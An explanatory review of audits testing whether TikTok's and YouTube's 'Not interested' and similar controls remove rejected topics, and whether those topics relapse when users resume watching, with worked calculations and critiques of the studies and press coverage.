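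average response so far + √(2 ln f(*t*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of times the system has shown the option, *t* is the number of rounds so far, and f(*t*) = 1 + *t* (ln *t*)². The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. For a topic that the system has shown 20 times, the bonus is 0.93 after 200 rounds. If the topic then stays out of the feed, its bonus reaches 1.20 after 20,000 rounds, so its priority slowly rises until the system tries it again. If the user skips the test clip, the bonus and the average both fall. If she watches it, the average rises, and more clips may follow.

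An outsider who sees a stray betting clip on TikTok can't tell whether it was shown as a test or because it is popular. Kaplan and colleagues ran an account that skipped every video and had never shown interest in any topic. Its 200 videos still included 17 about cooking (8.5%) and three about sports betting.

That background supply affects how easily someone can lapse. Suppose one user has rejected cooking and another has rejected betting. Each has an estimate of 0.11 for the rejected topic and watches every clip on it that appears, and the feed doesn't increase the supply. After 200 videos, the first user would have seen 17 cooking clips, raising the estimate to 0.85, while the second would have seen three betting clips, raising it only to 0.35. This may be one reason relapse was more common for cooking than for betting in the TikTok audit.

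More exploration doesn't necessarily protect the user. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to a simulated recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, her interests moved to extremes faster than they had without it, because the noise turned up items whose appeal grew faster than that of the items already in the feed. Larger amounts of noise slowed this shift. In a real feed, random tests could turn up the kind of betting clip that our user finds hardest to skip.

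A topic's return may also lead the feed to test fewer other topics. Baumann and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between how much TikTok amplified an account's interest and how many new hashtags the account encountered. If the same is true after a relapse, our user will see fewer new subjects that could replace betting.

### Retained memory or fast learning

A topic can return quickly because the feed has kept a record of the old interest, or because it learns any interest quickly, including a new one. A simple calculation shows how the two differ. Suppose a feed computes

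score = 0.7 × recent estimate + 0.3 × lifelong estimate

and shows betting clips regularly once the score reaches 0.5. The recent estimate follows the updating rule and stands at 0.11. For our user, the lifelong estimate is the 74% from her 89 watches and 32 skips, so her score is 0.30. A newcomer to betting has 0.11 for both estimates and a score of 0.11. The lifelong estimates change slowly, so the calculation treats them as fixed.

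Betting is below the threshold for both users. Our user needs to watch four clips to bring it back, while the newcomer needs to watch ten before it first appears. The platform's memory of our user's old interest accounts for the difference of six. The newcomer's feed changes through fast learning alone, and our user would also need ten clips if the platform erased her old interest.

| | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05 |
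|---|---|---|
| Feed uses the old interest | 4 watches | 8 watches |
| Platform has erased the old interest | 10 watches | 20 watches |

If memory causes most relapses, the platform can reduce them by deleting old watches or giving them less weight after a rejection. It would also have to clear the old interest from anywhere else it is stored. On X, for example, the persistent learned representation of the user might keep some of it after the watches were gone from the history. If fast learning is the main cause, clearing this data does little, because the feed would relearn the interest as quickly as it learns a new one.

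A slower learning rate helps in both cases, and Kalimeris and colleagues found in simulations that slower updates weakened the feedback loop. But it also makes the estimate fall more slowly when a user rejects a topic. At a rate of 0.05, 20 skips lower an estimate from 0.90 to 0.32, while the faster rate lowers it to 0.11.

It is still unknown which explanation fits TikTok. Every account that relapsed in the audit had watched the topic before rejecting it, so either explanation could account for the topic's return. Telling them apart requires a fresh-learner control, which is an account with no history of the topic that starts watching it when the relapse account resumes.

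## What the 2026 TikTok audit measured and found

Levi Kaplan and four colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston tested whether TikTok's feed returns to topics a user has rejected. Kaplan explains in *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, an article from the university's own Northeastern Global News, that they wanted to check complaints that the "Not Interested" button didn't remember people's preferences. They ran the experiments between 17 March and 22 April 2025 and published the paper on 25 May 2026, so the results describe the feed as it was more than a year before publication.

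Most earlier audits of TikTok used its website, which gets a minority of TikTok's traffic and until recently lacked many of the app's features. Kaplan and colleagues ran the Android app on simulated phones, where their software could swipe, watch videos and press "Not interested".

### One viewing history, many accounts

Each experiment had three phases of 200 videos. In Phase 1, an account signaled an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching the first 25 results, and then scrolling through 200 videos in its For You feed. It watched videos on the topic in full and skipped the rest after a random time between 0.2 and 2 seconds. A second account skipped every video in the same way, to measure how much of the topic TikTok shows to someone with no interest in it.

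The researchers then copied these accounts by recording the viewing data that the app had sent to TikTok during Phase 1 and submitting equivalent data for new accounts, without playing the videos. This let them start several accounts with the same viewing history and give each one different instructions. With real users, nobody can observe what the same person's feed would have shown if she had kept rejecting a topic.

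Each run used six accounts, which all scrolled at the same time.

| Account | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the topic watcher | skips everything | skips everything |
| Copy of the topic watcher | skips everything | watches the topic |
| Copy of the topic watcher | watches topic videos, then presses "Not interested" | the same |
| Copy of the topic watcher | watches topic videos, then presses "Not interested" | watches the topic without pressing |
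| Copy of the account with no interest | skips everything | skips everything |
| New account | skips everything | skips everything |

With five runs for each of the three topics, this made 15 runs and 90 accounts.

Kaplan and colleagues carried out Phase 1 only once per topic, so the five runs on each topic are not fully independent. All five cooking runs, for example, began from copies of a single cooking watcher. They show how TikTok responded to one viewing history on five occasions, rather than to five different users. Runs on the same topic often ended differently, and the starting history can't be the reason because they shared it.

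Phases 2 and 3 took place on the same day in every run, so the audit offers no evidence about whether a rejection still works after weeks or months. Northeastern Global News nonetheless describes Phase 3 as a test of the button's effectiveness "in the long term".

According to the paper, the researchers made all the copies before Phase 2, although the news article also describes fresh copies made after it. Two accounts that skipped everything in Phase 2 therefore had the same Phase 1 history and instructions, but each received its own 200 videos. The comparison between them is close but not exact, because they could enter Phase 3 having skipped different numbers of betting clips, such as 35 and 15.

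### Checking the copies and the labels

To check that copying worked, the researchers had one account watch cooking videos without searching first, then made four copies of it. They retrieved the next 200 videos in each feed without reporting any viewing to TikTok, because ordinary scrolling would have changed the feeds. All four copies received far more cooking videos than three new accounts did, and the amount did not differ significantly among the copies or between them and the original.

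This is good evidence that TikTok accepted the copied history, but weaker evidence that the copies were equivalent. A topic share of around 30% in 200 videos has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so two copies could differ by several points without the check detecting it. The researchers ran this check only for cooking.

The software also had to recognise each topic, so it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to answer yes or no to whether a video was about that topic. The model received each video's description, hashtags, some related search terms, and the creator's name and profile text. Four of the researchers labelled a sample of videos from the same information, and the model's answers usually matched their majority vote.

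| Topic | Share of on-topic videos the model found | Share of its "yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 79% | 97% |
| Fitness | 89% | 99% |
| Sports betting | 92% | 99% |

Neither the model nor the human raters saw the videos, so both could mislabel a clip in which someone talks through a bet under the caption "big Saturday", and the check wouldn't reveal the error.

The missed videos affect more than the count, because the accounts acted on the labels. When the model missed a cooking video, an account meant to watch cooking skipped it, and an account meant to reject cooking never marked it "Not interested". The signals of interest and rejection were therefore both a little weaker than the researchers intended.

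### How strong an interest the accounts built

By the end of Phase 1, topic videos made up a large part of each feed.

| Topic | Topic share, account that watched it | Topic share, account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% (89 of 200) | 8.5% (17) |
| Fitness | 38% (76) | 1.5% (3) |
| Sports betting | 44.5% (89) | 1.5% (3) |

Betting rose about thirtyfold and cooking about fivefold, to the same share of the feed. The measured share for cooking is probably too low. If the model missed a fifth of the cooking videos in the feed, as it did in the labelled sample, the true share was about 54%.

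The accounts scrolled through 200 videos in the feed and watched the 76 to 89 that were on their topic, plus the 25 from the search. Northeastern Global News wrongly wrote that each account watched more than 200 videos on its topic, and PCWPlus repeated this. The copies inherited only the views from the feed. TikTok therefore had less to unlearn in Phase 2 than these articles suggest, and far less than it would have for someone who had watched betting clips for a year.

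### Skipping compared with pressing the button

Before the main runs, the researchers tested whether rejection had any effect. They used six copies of the cooking watcher, in pairs, and two accounts with no interest in cooking. The pair that kept watching cooking had a topic share of 30.5%. The pair that skipped everything had 16%, and the pair that pressed "Not interested" had 4.75%, which did not differ significantly from the accounts with no interest. Relative to continued watching, skipping reduced cooking by 47.5% and pressing the button reduced it by 84.4%. These are averages over all 200 videos, including those shown before the feed had adjusted, so the shares at the end were probably lower.

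This took only about ten presses per account, since the two accounts that pressed the button received 19 cooking videos between them.

The pair that kept watching had a topic share of 30.5%, well below the original account's 44.5%, although it never rejected anything. One reason may be that the copies lacked the 25 videos from the search. Without this pair for comparison, the fall from 44.5% in Phase 1 to 16% in the skipping accounts would have looked like a 64% reduction caused by skipping.

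Topic videos became less frequent in all 15 main runs, but none of the runs included an account that kept watching during Phase 2, so for fitness and betting it is unclear how much of the decline would have happened anyway. The comparison between skipping and pressing doesn't have this problem, because those accounts ran side by side. Pressing led to significantly fewer topic videos than skipping in three of five cooking runs, three of five fitness runs and four of five betting runs. The other five runs showed no significant difference. Kaplan and colleagues describe skipping as equally effective in those runs, which goes too far because the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference.

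The accounts that pressed the button also sent a mixed signal, because the only videos they watched were about the topic they were rejecting. The topic still became less common in the cooking test, which suggests that TikTok gives a press considerably more weight than the viewing before it. A person who presses the button straight away sends a clearer rejection and might see a larger effect, while someone who presses it on one unwanted video in five would probably see a smaller one.

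### How often the topic came back

In Phase 3, half of the rejecting accounts began to watch the topic without rejecting it. The table counts the runs in which they relapsed, meaning they received significantly more topic videos than their twins.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
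| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Relapse happens on TikTok, at least to accounts that behave like those in the audit. The researchers made 30 comparisons at the 99% confidence level and found 16 relapses. If renewed watching had no effect, they would have expected less than one on average.

The evidence that pressing "Not interested" protects better than skipping is weaker. If relapse were equally likely after both, a gap as wide as 11 to 5 would still occur in about one experiment in 15. But the gap is more impressive because the pressing accounts relapsed less often even though the test made relapse easier to detect in them. A twin that keeps pressing the button usually receives fewer topic videos than one that keeps skipping, and a low count is easier to exceed by a statistically significant margin.

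There are two plausible reasons for this. TikTok may record a press and give less weight to later viewing because of it. Or the presses may have left so few topic videos in the feed that the account had little to watch when it resumed. If topic videos stayed at 5% of the feed, the account would see only ten in the next 200 videos. If the second reason is correct, the button delays the relapse, and more relapses would have appeared in a longer Phase 3.

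Betting relapsed in three of ten comparisons, against 13 of 20 for the other two topics. Betting and fitness videos were equally rare in the feed of the account that skipped everything, at three in 200 each, yet fitness relapsed twice as often, so a general scarcity of betting videos can't fully explain the difference. TikTok's rules restrict gambling content, which may limit how much of it the feed can deliver once an account shows interest again. But betting reached the same share as cooking in Phase 1, which counts against this explanation. With only ten comparisons for each topic, the difference may also be partly due to chance.

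### How large a relapse has to be

Kaplan and colleagues plot the number of topic videos each account received in Phase 3, but the text of the paper gives only the count of relapses, with no topic shares. That count includes small increases as well as large ones, because of how the test works. It compares two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, by calculating

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

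where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of videos, here 200 each, and *p* is the share in both feeds combined. The lower part of the fraction is the difference that chance would typically produce. A result above 2.58 is significant at the 99% level.

If an account that keeps pressing "Not interested" receives four cooking videos, or 2%, its twin needs only 15, or 7.5%, to count as a relapse, which gives z = 0.055 / 0.0213 = 2.59. That is below the 8.5% that TikTok delivered to an account with no interest in cooking. If a skipping account still receives 30 cooking videos, or 15%, its twin needs 51, or 25.5%. A relapse in the table could therefore mean that a topic has returned to its ordinary level, or that it fills a quarter of the feed or more.

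The researchers make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they write that many accounts "find their feeds dominated by such content again". The relapse test doesn't establish this, because it didn't count the feeds that a topic came to dominate. The researchers labelled each video only as on or off the run's topic, so they didn't measure how much of the feed any other topic filled. Some accounts may have reached a share near the 44.5% of Phase 1, which would almost certainly mean that the topic dominated their feeds.

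The test also doesn't show when a topic returned, because it adds up all 200 videos. If a topic stayed away for 150 videos and then came back strongly, the total might not be significant. Northeastern Global News reports that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes" and that cooking came back quickly. At an average of 1.1 seconds per skip, an account can skip 200 videos in under four minutes of viewing, while a person who spends 20 seconds on each would need more than an hour. The number of videos is therefore a more useful measure than minutes, but the paper's text doesn't state how many passed before a topic returned in Phase 3.

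### Did the topic return because the accounts stopped pressing?

The university's article says at the start that a topic returns once the user stops pressing "Not interested". Further down, it explains that the accounts in the second group "simply watched the videos instead", but later coverage left this out. Ammon News' *TikTok's "Not Interested" buttons fails you in merely a few minutes* (2026), a Jordanian repost of a Digital Trends article, says content rejected with the button returns "within minutes after a user stops using it" and doesn't mention that the accounts watched the videos.

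The claim is accurate for the pressing accounts in one respect. They had also watched every topic video in Phase 2, so their only change in Phase 3 was to stop pressing. But a reader would naturally picture someone who is still uninterested and has merely grown tired of the button. Such a person swipes past betting clips, whereas these accounts watched every one that the software recognised. The audit shows that earlier presses can stop suppressing a topic when the user keeps watching it, but it did not test rebound.

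The audit did not include an account that pressed "Not interested" in Phase 2 and skipped everything in Phase 3, which would have been the most informative addition. Such an account would behave much like our user when she has dealt with the worst of the betting clips and goes back to scrolling. If the topic stayed away, she could safely stop pressing. But skipping is also a form of rejection, so even this account would not isolate rebound. The researchers' method for checking the copies might come closer, because it retrieves a feed without reporting any viewing. They could have used it at intervals on an account that had pressed "Not interested" to see whether the topic returned while the account sent no viewing signals.

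Shopifreaks' *TikTok's 'not interested' feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) introduced several other errors. It wrongly attributes the study to Northwestern University in Illinois. It presents the 84% reduction as a result from 90 accounts and three topics, but the figure comes from the separate cooking test, in which two accounts pressed the button. It also reports that "even brief re-engagement resets it", but accounts in the audit resumed watching for a full 200 videos, and the researchers tested nothing shorter. It describes the button as apparently hidden on purpose, whereas Kaplan and colleagues call its position unintuitive and make no claim about TikTok's motives.

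The audit can't confirm another common reading, that TikTok remembered the old interest, because it had no fresh-learner control. The Phase 1 accounts are a poor substitute because they had a head start from the search and ran at least ten days before the accounts that relapsed. They do show that TikTok can learn these topics quickly, since they started with no history and reached 38% to 44.5% within 200 videos.

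### From test accounts to people

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The accounts could only watch, skip and mark videos "Not interested". Real users also like, share, comment, report videos, and follow or unfollow creators, and their location and browsing history may affect what they see. Few people reject a topic as consistently as software does. The researchers also studied TikTok at one point in time, and the company may have changed how the "Not interested" button works since.

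The most serious of these limits may be that the accounts had no other interests and never started watching anything else while rejecting cooking. A person who rejects betting clips usually keeps watching other things, such as football or comedy, and those videos take up space in the feed. An account that skips everything except one topic gives TikTok nothing else to recommend, which probably makes the topic harder to remove and quicker to return. But an interest built up over years might be more persistent than the accounts' recent one. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so real users' relapse rates could be higher or lower than those in the table.

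Copying an account's history also doesn't guarantee that TikTok treats the copy in the same way, because platforms constantly run experiments on subsets of their users. According to a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its US users to measure the effect on engagement. If TikTok had placed two twins in different groups of an experiment like this, their feeds could have differed for reasons unrelated to what they watched. Kaplan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Such differences would be unlikely to produce 16 relapses, all in the expected direction, but they might help explain why runs with the same starting history ended differently.

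The researchers also stress that their findings don't contradict users who find the button useless. A reduction can be statistically significant and still disappoint someone who expected the topic to disappear. In the cooking test, skipping nearly halved the topic's share, but about one video in six was still about cooking.

Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the five, went further in Northeastern Global News. He argued that a button that doesn't work as promised is a dark pattern, a design that misleads users, and therefore violates the EU's Digital Services Act. The audit supports this less firmly than he suggests. In the cooking test, the button sharply reduced the topic, and the relapses occurred in accounts that kept watching it. Whether that breaks a promise depends on what users could reasonably take "Not interested" to mean. Trattner (2026) argues in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*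 that such controls should state their scope and duration, because one user may want to see a topic less often, while another wants a temporary break from it or never wants it back. TikTok says its topic controls, which are separate from the button, don't remove subjects entirely. The company had not responded to the outlet's request for comment on the audit by publication.

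## What audits of YouTube and other feeds add

In the TikTok audit, accounts built an interest, rejected it and then returned to it. Most other audits only build an interest, or build one and then try to remove it. None of the audits in this section had an account reject a topic and then watch it again, so they can't show how often other feeds relapse. But they cover actions, topics and periods that Kaplan and colleagues did not test.

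### Removing a topic from YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested how watching videos on a topic brings more of it into YouTube's recommendations, and how well users can then remove it. They used 140 sock puppets (automated accounts), 139 of which ran successfully. They collected the data in August 2022, so the results describe YouTube as it was then. Each account watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), the US political left or the US political right. It then repeated a single action 40 times. Before and after each stage, the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and the top ten beside a playing video.

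Watching videos on a topic raised its average share of the homepage from 2–11%, depending on the topic, to 20–37%. The table shows how that share changed as the accounts repeated their assigned action.

| Repeated action | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only refresh the homepage | 20% to 22% | 32% to 38% | 20% to 34% | 32% to 42% | +32% |
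| Press "Not interested" | 18% to 0% | 42% to 2% | 28% to 10% | 26% to 2% | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | 20% to 0% | 32% to 24% | 30% to 0% | 24% to 4% | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | 28% to 10% | 44% to 22% | 30% to 16% | 36% to 24% | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | 20% to 4% | 30% to 10% | 24% to 28% | 32% to 16% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | 12% to 8% | 34% to 22% | 32% to 18% | 26% to 16% | −38% |
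| Dislike recommended videos | 20% to 8% | 42% to 14% | 32% to 24% | 26% to 34% | −30% |

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. The individual figures are rough because each percentage comes from five accounts with ten recommendations apiece, so a single video changes it by two percentage points. Deleting the history has a lower average than "Not interested" almost entirely because it failed on antitheism, though it did better on the political left.

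The accounts that only refreshed the homepage kept their topic, and its share rose in all four cases, though not significantly. These accounts had ignored every recommendation on 40 successive pages, whereas skipping everything on TikTok roughly halved the share of cooking videos. A plausible reason is that TikTok plays one video at a time and records how soon the user leaves it. YouTube's homepage shows a grid of thumbnails, and a user who clicks on none of them may not have looked at most of them. A topic may therefore take a long time to fade from the YouTube homepage if the user only ignores it.

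Three of the four topics all but disappeared for accounts that only removed videos from their watch history and never expressed any dislike. This suggests that YouTube's homepage in 2022 depended heavily on the stored list of watched videos. An account that pressed "Not interested" still had all of those videos in its history, and they might have counted again if it had gone back to the topic. Deleting them would have left the recommender with less evidence of the old interest. Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether deletion would have slowed a relapse, because no account resumed watching.

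They also checked where the remaining recommendations came from. "Don't recommend channel" mostly blocked the rejected channels, which supplied at most 2% of recommendations at the end, but other channels on the same topic supplied 16% to 24%. After "Not interested", those other channels supplied at most 10%. So on YouTube, "Not interested" apparently applies to something broader than a creator, and perhaps close to a topic.

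No action significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video, probably because Liu and colleagues always played a video on the topic the account was trying to remove. These recommendations did improve in an earlier audit by Tomlein and colleagues, but that audit compared recommendations beside a video promoting a conspiracy theory with those beside a video debunking it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the video being played may affect these recommendations more than anything the user did before.

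This means a rejected topic could still return to the homepage. If a friend sends our user a betting video and she opens it on YouTube, she may find several more beside it, even if she has rejected many on the homepage. Each one she watches goes into her history, which also shapes the homepage. The audit didn't test whether watching a few such videos would bring the topic back there.

### Why real users saw a weaker effect

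In September 2022, a month after Liu and colleagues collected their data, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study with much more discouraging results. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every recommended video on YouTube. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension used one of YouTube's own controls in the background, which the researchers had assigned at random. The study drew on 22,722 participants and almost 568 million videos.

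The researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the same person had rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the resemblance, and Gizmodo puts the number of pairs they reviewed at 40,000. The online summary, Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, gives the percentage of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
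|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

"Not interested" thus removed 88% of a topic in one study and prevented 11% of similar videos in the other. Repetition could account for much of the gap. The sock puppets had 40 opportunities to press the button, all on one topic and within a few hours, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked, as often as they felt like it. Suppose each press removes 11% of the similar recommendations that are still left. After *n* presses, the remaining fraction is

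0.89^*n*

which is 56% after five presses and 12% after 18. A reduction of 88% is therefore what 18 weak presses would produce. Neither study tested whether presses add up this way, but the two figures don't have to contradict each other.

"Don't recommend channel" did best in Mozilla's study but much worse than "Not interested" in Liu and colleagues' study. The difference probably comes from what the researchers counted, since repetition can't explain it. Mozilla counted videos that resembled a rejected one. These often come from the same channel, as in Gizmodo's example of a rejected Tucker Carlson video followed by another from Fox News, and blocking the channel removes all the ones it posted. Liu and colleagues counted videos on a topic from any channel, so blocking one channel left the others.

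The volunteers also kept using YouTube as they pleased. Liu and colleagues point out that some may have watched videos similar to the ones they rejected, or pressed YouTube's own buttons. Random assignment makes the comparison between YouTube's feedback controls fair, but it doesn't stop anyone from going back to a topic. Mozilla's percentages may therefore include some relapse as well as cases in which the button did little. The percentages are still the better guide to what one press will achieve. The sock puppets show what a determined user can achieve by pressing repeatedly while watching nothing else.

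Such cases are hard to classify, as one example in Mozilla's summary shows. On 8 December 2021, a participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of medical stories with nearly identical titles, and eventually the cookie dough video itself. Similar videos were still arriving a week after the removal, which suggests persistence. Another participant complained that "Eventually it always comes back", which sounds more like relapse or rebound. To classify that case, we would need to know what the participant had watched in the meantime.

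YouTube rejected Mozilla's criticism. A spokeswoman said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. Her statement is consistent with the controls applying a soft penalty, which can nearly clear a topic from the homepage if a user presses them repeatedly. It also means that YouTube never promised to remove whole topics, as many users hoped it would.

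Official audits apply a weaker test than either study. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how the accounting firm EY checked the recommender options on three of them. On YouTube, the auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an influence. On Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed in two almost identical reports that users could easily find and change the option. A control could pass either check and still leave a rejected topic filling a third of the feed. An auditor would have to measure the topic's share of the feed to find this out, and measure it again after the user resumed watching the topic to detect relapse.

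### How quickly TikTok picks up an interest

Several TikTok audits test only how an interest builds. They matter for relapse because a feed that learns any interest quickly can bring back a rejected one even without a stored record of it.

In the audit by Baumann and colleagues, feeds began to change after an average of about 66 videos for accounts interested in gaming, 140 for those interested in food and 93 for those interested in both. Around that point, the topic's share of the feed rose with each further video by roughly 0.9 percentage points for gaming and 0.5 for food. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food 52% of the food accounts' feeds.

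Baumann and colleagues estimate that feeds for the accounts with two interests settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food, although the accounts engaged with both topics in the same way. A strong second interest can apparently take much of a topic's share of the feed.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of this. They ran 68 accounts on TikTok's website in September 2025 and January 2026, most of them for up to an hour a day over 15 days. Before using the feed, each account searched for its assigned topics and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos on each. In the feed, it did the same with every video on those topics and skipped the rest.

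Half of the 64 accounts in the September experiment started with cooking and one contentious topic: US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory. Videos on their interests quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of them were about cooking. The other half started with only the contentious topic, though they also watched any cooking videos that turned up. Their feeds then developed very differently:

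| Starting topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on that topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

US politics soon reached 60% to 80% of the feed and stayed high. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking overtook them after five days. Vaccine and climate videos almost vanished, even though the accounts watched every one that matched their assigned view. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok treats topics prone to misinformation differently. They note that popularity alone can't explain the difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have been used a similar number of times. The accounts also skipped videos that took the opposite side, which could be part of the explanation, as TikTok may have treated those skips as a lack of interest in the topic.

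A topic can therefore fade from a TikTok feed without the user trying to reject it, and return without any change in the user's behavior. For the accounts that started with US politics, videos on their interests dropped to about 20% of the feed toward the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as periods of exploration. If an account had begun pressing "Not interested" on the third day and stopped on the fourth, the dip would have looked like a successful rejection and the recovery like a relapse. Running an otherwise identical account that doesn't press the button over the same days guards against this mistake, as long as the dips affect both accounts.

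In the same experiment, the accounts that had started with cooking and a contentious topic returned to the contentious topic after three days. They searched for it again and watched, liked and bookmarked another 25 videos about it. Their feeds hardly changed, and cooking continued to dominate. This result supports the suspicion that the TikTok relapse audit overstates the risk for people with other interests. It is only indirect evidence, because the accounts had never rejected the topic and they watched the new videos in search rather than in the feed.

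In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) automated the building stage. Their software learned by trial and error which interactions, such as likes, would steer TikTok toward a chosen topic. Such a tool could build test interests for a relapse audit, but they used it only to push feeds toward a topic.

The YouTube Shorts feed can respond to a viewer's interest even if the viewer has no account. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) started logged-out sessions from videos about Russia, China or a specific conflict involving one of them, and followed 50 recommendations from each. In some sessions, they played every video for three seconds. In others, they played each video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model rated its title on a scale from 0 to 2.

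Watching relevant videos for longer roughly doubled the total relevance of the recommendations for the broad Russia topic, from 8.1 to 15.9, but raised it only from 5.1 to 5.8 for the South China Sea dispute. Because the researchers had cleared the cookies and used no accounts, the recommender almost certainly adapted quickly to behaviour within the session, without a long-term viewing history. Even for Russia, the effect was modest. A total of 15.9 over 50 videos is an average of about 0.32 out of 2, so most recommendations had little to do with the topic. Dagtas and colleagues describe a "rapid narrowing of content diversity", which is hard to reconcile with such a low average.

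### Why one like may change nothing

These audits suggest that TikTok adapts within an hour or two of scrolling. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers collected viewing histories from 100 real TikTok users and found that the videos a person received after a like or share were no more similar to the liked or shared video than the videos they received before it.

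The researchers used a model that analyses images and sound to turn each video into a vector, and measured the distance between vectors. In their example, two gaming videos are 28 units apart, and each is about 58 units from a concert video. For more than 83,000 likes, they compared the average distance from the liked video to the videos before and after it. The ten videos after a like were, on average, 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before. With 100 videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35 units. Shares produced the same pattern.

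Masood and colleagues offer two explanations. A run of similar videos may put people in the mood to like one, so the videos before a like would be unusually similar to it regardless of what TikTok did next. Or TikTok may treat a like as a peak of engagement and start exploring other content. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows what the same users would have been shown without the like. The result shows that feeds don't visibly become more similar to a video after a user likes it, but it doesn't establish that the like had no effect.

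This is compatible with fast amplification. The accounts run by Baumann and colleagues rewatched, liked and followed at every opportunity, and their feeds still took dozens of videos to change, so a single like is unlikely to change a feed within ten. Some of those ten videos may also have been loaded before the like, since TikTok's website loads videos in batches of five to 11.

The effect of a response also depends on the system's existing estimate of the user's interest. People mostly give likes to things the system already predicts they will enjoy. Under the updating rule from the section on renewed watching, one more positive response hardly moves an estimate that is already high. A like from a long-standing cooking fan therefore changes the estimate much less than a watch by someone who has rejected cooking. Masood and colleagues averaged over all likes, so their result could hide a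 strong reaction to the rare surprising ones.

Their measure of similarity also captures more than topic. When they grouped the videos by similarity, the groups included people talking into microphones and influencers interviewing strangers in the street. A video of a man reading out betting odds might be rated closer to one of a man reviewing headphones than to a screen recording of a betting app. If betting clips increased after a like, the distances between videos might not show it clearly.

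One lapse may not visibly change our user's next few videos, but a whole evening of lapses could change her feed. After the first clip, she might wrongly conclude that watching is safe. The audits don't establish how many clips it takes to change a feed back, because those that measured speed started with new interests, and an old interest might return sooner.

Masood and colleagues also found that people's main interests change a lot from day to day. On a given day, a user spent about half their viewing time on five of the 100 groups, but about four of those five were different the next day. A topic that disappears and returns two days later may be part of this ordinary turnover, which is another reason not to diagnose relapse from one person's impression of their feed.

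### What people expect "Not interested" to do

Many people never explicitly reject a topic. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users there. About 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to get rid of them.

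People who had used the controls rated "Don't recommend channel" the most effective, with an average of 4.1 out of 5, followed by deleting items from their history (3.8), "Not interested" (3.4) and "Dislike" (2.5). This ranking differs from the sock-puppet results, in which "Not interested" worked best, but largely matches Mozilla's field results. The ratings may accurately reflect how well the buttons work when people press them only occasionally. It is also easier to notice that a blocked channel has disappeared than that a topic has become less common.

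Mozilla's own survey is bleaker, although its summary goes too far in stating that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations "at all". A large minority of those surveyed, 39%, felt this way, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation Shows That YouTube’s User Controls are Ineffective*.

Hong (2025), in *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, interviewed 28 Instagram users who had pressed the button more than 12 times in the previous year. Instagram keeps a record of these presses, so participants could look back at the actual posts and explain each press. Hong recruited them mainly through university communities in South Korea, and they used the button far more than most people do, so their views aren't representative, but they do show that people press the same button for many different reasons.

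Some participants wanted never to see a kind of post again, such as sexual content that might embarrass them if a friend saw their screen, or posts about university entrance exams that brought back bad memories. Others had nothing against the subject. One enjoyed dancing but was tired of seeing the same dance challenge and wanted less of it. Another kept watching craft videos "almost as if I am mesmerized", regretted the lost time, and pressed the button to stop them from appearing. If all these people resumed watching, the dance fan might be glad to have the topic back, but the craft viewer would again be losing time to the videos.

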